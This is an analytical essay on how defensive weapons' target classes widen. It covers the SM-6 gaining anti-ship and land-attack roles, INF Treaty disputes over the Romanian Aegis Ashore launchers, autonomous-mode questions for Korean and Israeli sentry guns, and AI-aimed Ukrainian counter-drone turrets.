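The SM-6 went to sea on the destroyer Kidd in November 2013, as a weapon against aircraft and cruise missiles. Older Standard missiles depend on a ship's radar to light up the target, but the SM-6 has its own radar transmitter, so it can home on objects beyond the ship's horizon. A version introduced in 2015 could also stop ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight.

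On 3 February 2016 Secretary of Defense Ash Carter told sailors in San Diego that the SM-6 missile would now attack ships as well. He called this "a brand-new capability" and said the Navy had tested it in secret the month before. In that test the destroyer John Paul Jones fired an SM-6 at the retired American frigate Reuben James and sank it.

Calling the anti-ship capability "brand-new" was an exaggeration. American warships had hit an Iranian missile boat with Standard missiles in April 1988, and USNI News' *SecDef Carter Confirms Navy Developing Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile for Cruisers, Destroyers* (2016) noted that the SM-2 also had an anti-surface mode. What was new was the range of more than 200 nautical miles, at a top speed of Mach 3.5. Raytheon would say only one thing about the hardware, that the missile's next version, Block IA, added satellite navigation. When USNI News asked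 a senior defence official in 2015 whether an anti-ship version was coming, the official replied, "you will never get anyone to confirm that". So for at least part of that period, the public description of the missile's target class lagged behind the Navy's intentions.

The change made sense because a ship has a fixed number of cells and cannot easily reload them at sea, so every missile that can do two jobs frees space for something else. Carter presented it as a bargain for taxpayers. The Navy was also adapting the Tomahawk, a land-attack missile, to hit ships, and had tested it against a moving barge in February 2015, according to Fortune's *The U.S. Navy Is Turning Its Missiles Into Ship Killers* (2016). Since both an air-defence missile and a land-attack missile could now sink ships, the labels "defensive" and "offensive" no longer described the contents of a launcher.

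The SM-6 is imperfectly suited to attacking ships. Its 64-kilogram fragmentation warhead is right for aircraft, but dedicated anti-ship missiles such as the Harpoon carry warheads of more than 200 kilograms. CSIS cites the naval analyst James Holmes, who expected an SM-6 to temporarily disable a large warship more often than sink it. The Pentagon's testers had also been reporting a "classified performance deficiency" in the missile's original role since 2013. They had not seen it conclusively resolved by 2017, and by then the Navy had added ballistic missiles and ships to the list of targets.

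Air-defence weapons are treated leniently partly because an incoming missile is always a military object, whereas a radar echo on the sea 200 miles away may be a container ship. The firing ship is usually too far away to identify the echo with its own radar, so it must rely on an aircraft, a satellite or another vessel. A faster missile slightly reduces the risk that its seeker will lock onto the wrong ship, because the target has less time to move. At the 1.03 kilometres a second that CSIS gives for the SM-6, 200 nautical miles takes about six minutes, in which a ship making 30 knots moves three miles. A subsonic missile would take around 25 minutes, and the target could be more than twelve miles from its last known position, possibly with other ships closer to the aim point. Greater speed does not correct an identification that was wrong at launch.

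The SM-6 can still shoot down aircraft now that it has an anti-ship mode capable of sinking a frigate, whereas the satellite modification left the missile unable to perform its original role. The Navy has therefore had no reason to remove the anti-ship mode.

### The launchers in Romania

In 2016 the United States declared a missile-defence site at Deveselu, Romania, operational. The site, known as Aegis Ashore, is essentially part of a destroyer rebuilt on land, with the same type of radar. *A Decade of U.S.-Romanian Missile Defense Cooperation* (Dodge, 2021) reports that it has 24 SM-3 interceptors in Mk 41 launchers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, lists its targets as medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles.

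Russia objected that the launchers violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and their launchers. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, so the Tomahawk was legal in a Mk 41 at sea, but Russia argued that a Mk 41 on land was a launcher for a banned type of cruise missile.

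The INF Treaty exempted any type of interceptor that its owner had developed and tested only for use against objects "not located on the surface of the earth". The SM-3 met this condition even after it was used against a satellite in 2008, because a satellite is not on the earth's surface. On a plain reading, the SM-6 would have lost the exemption through a single test, when one hit the Reuben James. This had no legal effect, since the SM-6 was at sea and its published range is 370 kilometres. The ABM Treaty of 1972 had restricted a change in the other direction, the upgrading of air-defence missiles to stop ballistic missiles.

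The treaty's wording was less helpful for launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, updated on the day the treaty lapsed in August 2019, calls the definitions "somewhat circular" because a ground-launched missile is one fired from a ground launcher, and a ground launcher is one that fires ground-launched missiles. It nevertheless agrees with the United States that the Mk 41 launcher did not meet the definition, because nobody had fired a cruise missile from one on land.

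In December 2017 the US State Department also gave a technical answer, saying that the Romanian system shared "some of the same structural components" with the ship's launcher but lacked the software, fire-control hardware, support equipment and other infrastructure needed to launch a Tomahawk. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, had earlier conceded that the Romanian system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. Theodore Postol, a physicist and long-standing critic of American missile defence, rejected the technical answer in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* (2019), arguing that the sites in Romania and Poland could store and fire Tomahawks.

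Satellite photographs can't show whether a launcher can fire Tomahawks. Launchers that can and launchers that can't have the same hatches when seen from above, and the differences that the State Department listed are in computers and equipment cabinets indoors. Earlier arms-control agreements addressed this problem by requiring similar systems with different purposes to have "functionally related, observable differences", meaning visible features that affect what the system can do. The INF Treaty had no such requirement, and the United States did not build the Romanian launchers with such a difference. The Federation of American Scientists concluded in *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* that, without some transparency, Russia had only an American promise to rely on.

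The satellite shot makes the Russian worry easier to understand. In 2008 engineers took no more than a month to prepare an Aegis ship, the USS Lake Erie, for a new kind of target, mainly by rewriting software. The comparison is imperfect because the SM-3 already worked with Aegis, whereas a Tomahawk needs its own mission planning and control equipment, which technicians would have to bring to Romania and connect. But a rival who had watched the 2008 shot would reasonably doubt that missing software was a lasting barrier.

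The United States had its own complaint, about a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729, and outside observation worked better in that case. American intelligence saw Russia fly the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for naval missiles, and then fly the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the two kinds of test indicated a banned weapon. It took years to establish this, but intelligence services had flights to watch, and they have nothing comparable to observe when software sits unused in a Romanian deckhouse.

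### Two offers to inspect

According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russian diplomats proposed an exchange in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia would display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, and the United States would demonstrate that no one could convert the launchers in Romania to fire cruise missiles of that range. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. A week later, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign attachés and the press. Officials from the United States and its NATO allies stayed away, partly because, they argued, no one could determine the missile's range from a stationary canister.

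That objection was sound, and it applies to Romania too. A tour of Deveselu could have shown what equipment was there that day, but not that nobody would add more later.

Washington made the second offer three years later, as Russian troops massed around Ukraine. In a confidential paper of January 2022, which the Spanish newspaper El País obtained, the United States said it was ready to discuss "a transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the Romanian site or the matching site in Poland. In return, it wanted similar access to two Russian missile bases of its choice. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the Pentagon appeared to confirm the document was genuine, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals* (2022) presents the offer alongside Russia's demands. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the inspections never took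 place.

Russia asked in 2019 for proof that conversion was impossible, which hardly any inspection could supply. The American offer of 2022 covered only whether Tomahawks were present, which inspectors can check by opening 24 cells. Repeating the check as often as the host allowed would have given some warning of a change. Checking the software would have required more, such as a cryptographic report from the site's computers on what they were running. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that nothing would have satisfied Vladimir Putin, because his main objection was to having missile defences in Europe at all. That may be right, but an inspection for Tomahawks was worth offering in 2019, when the treaty might still have been saved.

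### What the August 2019 test proved

The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the Pentagon launched a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists said the arrangement looked improvised, with the launcher apparently bolted to a semi-trailer.

Russia could now point out that a Mk 41 on land fires Tomahawks. Pentagon spokesman Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver replied that the launcher was a Mk 41 but the system was not the one in Romania, which he said was "not configured to fire offensive weapons of any type". Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Common Dreams (2019) that the test neither proved nor disproved the American claim about Europe.

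Korda is right that the flight is no evidence of what the Romanian deckhouse contained, because the trailer presumably carried or was connected to the equipment that the United States said Romania lacked. But the flight does show that the launcher's structure doesn't prevent it from firing cruise missiles from land. A small team can make a Mk 41 do so by attaching the right electronics, without building a new weapon. The American case therefore depended entirely on that equipment being absent, which Russia had no way to check.

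The test would also have changed the legal position if the treaty had still been in force. The State Department had argued in its dispute with Russia that once a launcher fires a banned missile, all launchers of that type are banned. Under that rule, whether the Romanian launcher was banned would have depended on whether it was the same "type" as the one on the trailer. The United States said the Romanian launcher was different even from the one on its ships, despite their shared name and structure.

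### Ground launchers up to 2026

After the treaty ended, the Army wanted a medium-range ground-based missile, and in November 2020 it picked the SM-6 and the Tomahawk. The resulting system, Typhon, is a finished version of what the Pentagon had improvised in 2019, with four cells derived from the Mk 41 on each trailer. The Army sent a battery to the Philippines in April 2024, and in July 2025 soldiers in northern Australia used Typhon to sink a target at sea with an SM-6. The Navy has also put four Mk 41 cells into a shipping container, and in October 2023 a small warship, the Savannah, fired an SM-6 from such a container at a surface target. In the summer of 2024 the Navy revealed an SM-6 version carried by fighter jets.

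The SM-6's land-attack role received less publicity than its anti-ship role. By 2015, Navy commanders had suggested that satellite navigation and a fragmentation warhead would let the missile strike targets ashore. In July 2024, the American and German governments listed it, with the Tomahawk and a hypersonic weapon, among the "long-range fires" they planned to base in Germany. CSIS's entry on the SM-6, last revised in January 2026, classes it as both a surface-to-air and a surface-to-surface missile and says the Navy has upgraded it for strike missions, although an older passage in the entry still describes land attack as a possible future role. In February 2026, the United States and the Philippines agreed to increase deployments of advanced American missile systems in the Philippines.

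In August 2025, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, citing Typhon's deployments to the Philippines and Australia. Its case was stronger than it had been over Romania, because the United States openly describes Typhon as a strike weapon. But a Typhon battery loaded with SM-6s could also defend an airfield against aircraft, and someone who sees the trailers cannot tell which missiles are in the cells or what orders the crew has.

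### Russia's S-300 strikes on the ground

Russia has used its own air-defence missiles against land targets, which is roughly what it accused the United States of preparing to do in Romania. From the summer of 2022, Russian forces fired missiles from the S-300, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft system, at towns in Ukraine, including Mykolaiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia. In July 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence attributed this to a shortage of purpose-built ground-attack missiles and said the crews were using a secondary mode of the weapon.

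The SM-6 gained ships as targets after a test against a real hull. A cabinet member announced the change, and better navigation was on the way. The S-300 strikes, by contrast, were a wartime expedient. The governor of Mykolaiv said that Russia had fitted some of the missiles with satellite guidance, but the British ministry expected many to miss because the missile was not optimised for the task and its crews had little training in it. The warhead is designed to shred an aircraft with fragments, so it does little damage to a bunker but can kill or injure many people in the open. On 30 September 2022, missiles that Ukrainian officials identified as S-300s struck a line of civilian cars waiting on the edge of Zaporizhzhia and killed about thirty people.

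## Sentry guns on borders and fences

Sentry guns are designed to shoot people, unlike Phalanx and the Standard Missile, which are designed to hit equipment. A sentry gun is a gun turret, usually on a tower or beside a fence, with cameras and software that detect anyone approaching and keep the gun pointed at them. Armies had long used mines for the same purpose. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, which were the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II from South Korea and Sentry Tech from Israel. In nearly all documented use a soldier in a control room fires the gun, so few sentry guns are autonomous defensive systems in the strict sense. But at least one model can fire without a soldier after a change of setting, and people are the most contested target class.

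### What the cameras can tell

All three models combine ordinary and infrared cameras, and their software looks for the heat and movement of a human body. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock onto a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reports that when South Korea's commerce ministry unveiled an armed guard robot for the northern border, it said the machine could distinguish people from vehicles at up to 1.2 miles in daylight. Sensors can make few finer distinctions than that, and Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that sentry guns cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

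In the terms of the speed-gate example, the target class C is hostile intruders, and the profile P is warm, moving things the size of a person. P includes nearly all of C, but also every farmer, refugee and child who comes within range. Better sensors can reduce such false matches for a ship's gun, because a missile and a helicopter differ in speed and size, but a sharper camera can't measure the allegiance and intent that distinguish an infiltrator from a farmer. A soldier who surrenders also stops being a lawful target, so a person can leave C in a few seconds while remaining in P.

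Manufacturers have added some features for judging whether a person is a threat. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms held high as surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. These features help only in narrow cases. For example, a wounded man may be unable to raise his arms. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, lists as an open question whether robots would recognise a wounded soldier and hold fire.

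DODAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II, was also reportedly working on a software update to tell friend from foe by uniform. The gun would miss infiltrators in ordinary clothes if it fired only at enemy uniforms, and would treat every civilian as a foe if it fired at anyone not in a friendly uniform.

### The SGR-A1 and the disputed autonomous mode

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. Its stated target is anyone who intrudes there. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) says the SGR-A1 can spot people up to two miles away, issue a spoken warning and fire a light machine gun at up to 800 metres.

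Sources disagree about where the SGR-A1 has been deployed. Velez-Green cites reports of a test in the Korean DMZ in 2010 and of several working units. Boulanin and Verbruggen say South Korea never fielded the gun there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone. Guns placed just south of the zone and pointing into it would fit most of both accounts. Boulanin and Verbruggen also say that the South Korean army tried the gun in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017. According to SecurityInformed, a trade site, Samsung reported a successful deployment in the Panama Canal Zone, but a manufacturer's claim is weak evidence of use.

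Sources disagree more sharply about whether the robot can fire on its own. Lin and colleagues wrote that either a soldier or the robot could fire, the robot doing so in a "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". A slide by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which the American defence-industry association NDIA has posted, also describes an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision to fire. Samsung denied this, telling *Popular Science* in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. A spokesman repeated in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically.

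Several later accounts support Samsung's. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against such weapons and had little reason to play down the danger, described the gun as firing "if a human grants the command". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records a participant at an expert meeting saying that the Korean guns kept a human in the loop, meaning that they fire only on a person's order. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the SGR-A1 can only alert an operator, and that each gun needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

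Velez-Green traces one of the first reports of the SGR-A1's autonomy to the leader of Samsung's team, Myung Ho Yoo, who said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it. The inference is weak, because an engineer might equally say this about a machine that cannot fire alone. He concedes that outsiders cannot be sure, and suspects that Samsung and the government could not have admitted to an autonomous mode if one existed. The evidence for remote control is better, and none of these accounts describes an SGR-A1 shooting at anyone by itself.

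### The Super aEgis II and its password

DODAAM, the manufacturer of the Super aEgis II, itself acknowledges that the gun has an autonomous mode. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, DODAAM originally built the gun to do everything alone, including using a loudspeaker to question and warn the people it detected. Prospective buyers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then revised the gun to offer three modes.

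| Mode | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Enters a password to unlock the gun, then gives the command to fire |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can override the gun |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in real time |

DODAAM says all its customers use the first mode. It is encouraging in one way that armies wanting to buy the gun asked for this restraint, though no treaty required them to. A password also stops a careless or unauthorised soldier from firing.

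The safeguard is a weak restraint on the gun's owner. The same army holds the password and chooses the mode, and nothing in the public descriptions suggests that it would need DODAAM's permission or a new part to change either. DODAAM could have removed the gun's ability to fire autonomously but made it optional, and Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot*, a specification listing, still lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety". DODAAM's statement about its customers could have been true when it was made and false a week later, and a guard on the far side of the fence would see no change in the turret. Buyers were cautious because they feared errors, so an army that came to trust the software would lose its motive for keeping the safeguard.

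The safeguards determine who decides to fire, but they don't change the target class. The software detects the same human heat and movement in every mode.

Automatic fire is less necessary on a border than on a ship. A person running at five metres a second takes over two and a half minutes to cover 800 metres, while Phalanx has only seconds to stop a missile. Velez-Green counters that the threat on the Korean border is a mass attack or a sniper, not one runner. The border is 250 km long, and operators who must approve every shot could lose track of several groups crossing at once. This is a fair argument for having an automatic mode in wartime, but it hardly justifies leaving that mode on during an ordinary night.

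Accounts of where the guns went also vary. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite reports that the guns were exported to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they protect air bases and some critical infrastructure. StrategyPage (2020) reports that the South Korean army bought most of them for the DMZ. It adds that when North Korean troops fired across the border in May 2020, apparently by accident, South Korean soldiers tried to use a remotely controlled machine gun, but it failed because of a "system problem".

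### The guns on the Gaza barrier

Israel's army calls its version of Sentry Tech Roeh-Yoreh, or See-Shoot. Its stated target is infiltrators approaching the fence. Early descriptions made the system sound highly automated. Shachtman (2009), in *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?*, wrote of "automated kill zones" that would link guns, ground sensors and drones along the 60 km border. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) gave the heavier guns a range of 2,000 metres and estimated that 16 or 17 towers could cover the whole border. That estimate fits the range, since each tower reaches two kilometres in both directions. Some towers have lighter guns that reach 800 metres, and covering the border with those alone would take nearly 40 towers.

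In practice, soldiers fire these guns. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers activating them from a command centre. At the ICRC's meeting, a speaker explained that the computer detects people and alerts an operator, who decides whether to attack. When a participant asked whether Sentry Tech could also fire by itself, the speaker answered that armies used it only by remote control, which leaves open what the gun could do with different software.

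The operators watching the screens therefore have the difficult work. Michigan Public (2016) visited the observation room at Nahal Oz, where young soldiers watched Gaza around the clock and saw farmers leading donkeys, a family's damaged home being slowly repaired, and suspected militants on motorcycles. Unlike in the DMZ, people live and work close to the barrier. StrategyPage reported that dozens of "Palestinian terrorists" had died trying to reach the areas that the towers guard. The operators had to judge from a distance whether each of them was a terrorist, which no camera could have established.

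On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones carrying explosives to knock out cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns along the fence, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. Ynetnews' *Step-by-step* describes footage of a drone striking a See-Shoot position. A remotely operated gun needs power, a camera, a link and a soldier at the other end, and it stops working if it loses any of them. After such a defeat, an army could face pressure to let its guns fire by themselves when the link fails, which would be a mistake if the camera were also gone.

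More recent reports concern guns away from the fence. *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026) cites rights groups and local journalists who say that Israel has mounted remotely operated machine guns on 23 cranes inside Gaza. Researchers at the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights say they have documented attacks with these guns on civilian areas. UNICEF said in June 2026 that a crane-mounted gun had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. Nobody has shown that the cranes carry the same system as the fence. But if the reports are right, Israel has moved from shooting people who approach a barrier to shooting people where they live, and having a soldier at the controls throughout did not prevent that change.

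### From the fence to the checkpoint

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely controlled turret over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. The turret came from Smart Shooter, not the company that made the Gaza guns. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a copy of a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, states that the turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said that the pilot program would use only sponge-tipped bullets and that it did not plan to use live fire by remote control.

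The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) reports that by November there were also two turrets above the Al Arub refugee camp. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly covered the camp in tear gas, and the army now listed gas among the munitions being tested. So the limit the army had announced for Hebron did not hold for the programme as a whole, even in its first months.

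The target class is different too. A stone-thrower at a roadblock is usually a matter for police, and the turret fires at protesters, whom no army could lawfully machine-gun for protesting. Less-lethal rounds make this use easier to defend, although Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem points out that sponge bullets can kill. The rounds are also easy to swap for lethal ones. In the same article, Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, says that without international norms such systems will eventually use deadly force.

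Press coverage often overstates what these turrets do by calling them robotic or autonomous. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, says a person always selects the target and the munition. The soldier can lock the turret onto one person in a crowd, or even onto a part of the body, and the system then fires once it has allowed for wind, distance and movement. A camp resident told Euronews (2022) that a soldier who sees a little boy "presses a button or something and it fires by itself". This is compatible with Mor's account, because the computer times the shot after the soldier has chosen the target.

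An aiming system of this kind has no built-in target class, since it follows whatever the user marks. Smart Shooter sells it as a way to make small arms more accurate and lethal. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli think tank INSS, lists the company's product among the systems for shooting down small drones. An army can therefore buy the technology for use against drones, which few people would oppose, and then use it against people with little alteration.

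Other makers advertise similar flexibility. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin's latest* quotes Samsung sales literature that offered the SGR-A1 with real or rubber bullets and a "lethal or non-lethal weapon" for "various missions". The Super aEgis II's specification lists a machine gun, a grenade launcher and a portable anti-aircraft missile. An Israeli soldier said the Jaguar, an armed robotic vehicle on the Gaza border, could mount almost any weapon, including crowd-dispersal equipment, according to The National Interest's *What Are Robot Soldiers Doing on the Gaza Border Wall?* (2021). These statements describe what a customer could fit, while the West Bank turrets are the documented case of crowd control.

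### Whether the zone or the machine tells people apart

Velez-Green makes the best case for autonomous sentry guns. He argues that they don't get tired, frightened or vengeful, as soldiers on a quiet border do, and that better defences deter an invasion that would kill far more people than any gun. The gun warns intruders and can recognise surrender, and a supervisor can switch it off, though he admits that this might come too late for the first person wrongly shot. His most important point is that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that anyone within range is presumably a combatant. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that some lawyers accept a version of this argument, in which even unsupervised fire could be lawful where a commander can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the force would be proportionate. Other lawyers think the gun's inability to recognise a civilian makes such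 use unlawful anywhere.

The weakness of the argument is that it relies entirely on the zone to distinguish enemies from other people. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. That presumption depends on fences, minefields and a guarded border, none of which is part of the gun, and it is imperfect even in Korea. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) mentions a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing, and Velez-Green says only that most North Korean refugees take another route.

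He accepts that the same gun would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico, and proposes that defensive robots be stationary and short-ranged. Those limits would keep a gun from reaching deep into a neighbour's territory, but its owner could still move it elsewhere, as the trials in Iraq and Afghanistan show. If the gun had still used Samsung's rule in Iraq, it would have classified every Iraqi who walked up to the wire as an enemy.

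Human Rights Watch (2023) objects more fundamentally, describing Israel's turrets and surveillance as part of a slide towards "digital dehumanization". On this view, a closed zone does not solve the problem, because the machine still reduces a person to a pattern of data. That is one reason for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. But a ban limited to autonomous fire would not remove the turrets in Hebron, because a soldier fires them.

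## Counter-drone guns and interceptors

Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. The most common is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that carries explosives. Russia calls its versions Geran. Ukraine has too few air-defence missiles to fire one at each drone, so its engineers have put machine guns on motorised mounts and use software to aim them. These turrets resemble Phalanx more than the sentry guns in Korea or Gaza, because they are meant to shoot at machines in the air and have only seconds to hit them.

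The best known is Sky Sentinel, a trailer-mounted turret that costs about $150,000. Much of what the public knows about it comes from UNITED24 Media, whose praise of the weapon may be biased because it is the news outlet of a Ukrainian government platform that collects donations to buy the turrets.

### How an AI-aimed turret works

Sky Sentinel carries a heavy machine gun, such as the 12.7 mm (.50 calibre) M2 Browning, and can turn through a full circle. An external radar detects an approaching object and sends its position to the turret. The turret needs this cue because a camera that can see far covers only a small patch of sky. Khyzhak ("Predator"), a smaller Ukrainian turret, searches by camera alone. Espreso's *From helicopters to robot boats* (2025) explains that Khyzhak's detection camera covers 48 degrees, so the turret must keep rotating at about 10 degrees a second. Any one direction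 can therefore go unwatched for 31 seconds. In that time a drone flying at 200 km/h covers 1.7 km, more than twice the 800-metre range of Khyzhak's guns.

Once the camera has found the object, software uses the target profile to decide whether it is a drone or a bird. The developers haven't published this profile. The turret then follows the object, measures its distance, speed and direction, allows for wind, and works out where to aim.

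A heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly a second and a half to travel a kilometre, so the gun must aim well ahead of a moving drone. For a drone crossing in front of the gun, the lead is the drone's speed multiplied by the bullet's flight time. Kabachynskyi writes in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* (May 2025) that Sky Sentinel can handle speeds of 200, 400 and 800 km/h.

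| Target's speed | Time to fly the last kilometre to the gun | Lead on a crossing target 1 km away |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km/h (56 m/s) | 18 seconds | about 80 m |
| 400 km/h (111 m/s) | 9 seconds | about 170 m |
| 800 km/h (222 m/s) | 4.5 seconds | about 330 m |

At the highest speed, a 5% error in the speed estimate puts the burst about 17 metres off. Slack in the mount can also cause a miss, and the engineers told Kabachynskyi that a millimetre of it could put the shot several dozen metres off. That is plausible only if the slack is very close to the axis on which the gun turns. A millimetre of slack five centimetres from the axis shifts the shot by 20 metres at a range of one kilometre. But even a two-metre error would be enough to miss a small drone.

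Finally, the gun fires a burst into the drone's path. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer in Ukraine's air force, describes the drone flying into a cloud of shrapnel. Sky Sentinel fires conventional bullets, so he presumably means a dense burst of them.

### Who authorises the shot

Both turrets automate every step before firing. According to Khomenko, in *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered "Khyzhak" Turret to Counter Fiber-Optic Drones on Front Line*, Khyzhak detects a drone, tracks it and calculates the interception, and the operator confirms the strike with one command. Because the operator must confirm, Khyzhak is not strictly an autonomous defensive system, although the operator does little more than approve the strike.

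Accounts of Sky Sentinel are less clear. Kabachynskyi wrote that once it receives radar data, it does everything, including firing, "all on its own". *Sky Sentinel* (2026), an April paper for the U.S. Army, likewise describes a system that detects, tracks and engages targets autonomously, and recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap, automated defences. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret handles aiming and ballistics.

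Together, these accounts suggest an operator-supervised weapon that can fire without a command. They don't prove it, since someone who monitors a screen may also have to press a button. Statements by Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, don't settle the question either. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) reports him saying that the turrets use artificial intelligence "to eliminate the human factor", which sounds as if they can fire without a person's approval. In a television interview the same day, quoted in *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026), he spoke of eliminating "human error" and of aiming at fast targets, both of which a turret could do while still waiting for a person's command to fire.

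Faster drones create pressure to drop the operator's command to fire. They can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. An operator can confirm a shot in six seconds but hardly has time to check what the software has found.

Interceptor drones, which fly into or explode near an attacking drone, raise the same uncertainty. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that one Ukrainian system automates 95% of the interception. The figure is of little use here because it doesn't show whether the decision to strike is in the other 5%.

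### From propeller drones to jets

Russia began using jet-powered drones in large numbers against Kyiv in late summer 2026. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in October that Ukraine was stopping 85 to 92% of ordinary Shaheds but only about 50 to 70% of jet drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia's Jet-Powered Drones*.

He also announced that more than 12 turrets were in place in the capital and that eight more would go to the surrounding region. Some of them stand on bridges. On 5 October Ihnat confirmed that turrets had already shot down jet drones, including the Geran-5, the largest and fastest of the new models. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that he had at first doubted they could. He put their range at a little over a kilometre and said they needed favourable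 conditions and a suitable angle of approach.

A gun with a range of one kilometre covers about three square kilometres, so twelve of them cover less than 5% of Kyiv and can protect only chosen sites. The developers' estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets must also refer to protecting chosen sites. Drones are easier to hit near these sites. Khrapchynskyi points out that attacking drones come down low near the end of their flight, and that one aimed at Kyiv's North Bridge slowed down to line up its dive.

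Jet drones may not have been a new target class for Sky Sentinel, though UNITED24 Media writes that its targets "have expanded" to include them. The May 2025 description already covered cruise missiles and objects flying at 800 km/h, although a prototype had by then shot down only four Shaheds. LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Ukrainian General Staff again listed cruise missiles, "under certain conditions", among the targets of the turrets it had sent to the Sumy region. The fundraising platform UNITED24 (2026) counted five of these turrets and listed targets from small piloted drones to jet-powered Shaheds.

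On this evidence, jet drones were already in the gun's advertised target class and the gun became able to hit them, much as upgrades let the Phalanx hit missiles it would previously have missed. However, the evidence is a journalist's article, not an approval document. If the army's own papers named only propeller drones in 2025, then someone enlarged the class.

Militarnyi's *Lasar's Group Used P1-SUN JetKiller to Destroy Russian Geran-5* calls the Geran-5 a small cruise missile, whereas the air force calls it a drone. If a rule allowed a turret to engage drones but not missiles, whether the turret could engage the Geran-5 would depend on which label was used.

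Widening a target profile can make mistakes more likely even when the class stays the same. Ukraine also sends F-16 fighters after jet drones, so a friendly jet may be chasing the object that a turret is tracking. A profile widened to include faster, larger objects comes closer to including the fighter. The gun's short range lowers the risk of a mistake, and so does the closure of Ukraine's airspace to airliners since February 2022. Kabachynskyi summarizes the target class as "if it flies and enters Sky Sentinel's zone", with an exception for birds. Such a broad class is tolerable over Kyiv because the closure removes most of the aircraft that the turret would otherwise have to distinguish from targets, but it would be reckless over a city with a working airport.

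People on the ground are still at risk, and officials have warned residents to keep away from windows when the turrets fire. Khrapchynskyi insists that the guns aren't shooting towards apartments and attributes the danger to falling wreckage and exploding warheads. He doesn't account for bullets that miss, and the Kyiv turrets reportedly use ordinary ammunition, not the self-destroying rounds of the land-based Phalanx.

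### Interceptor drones and new models

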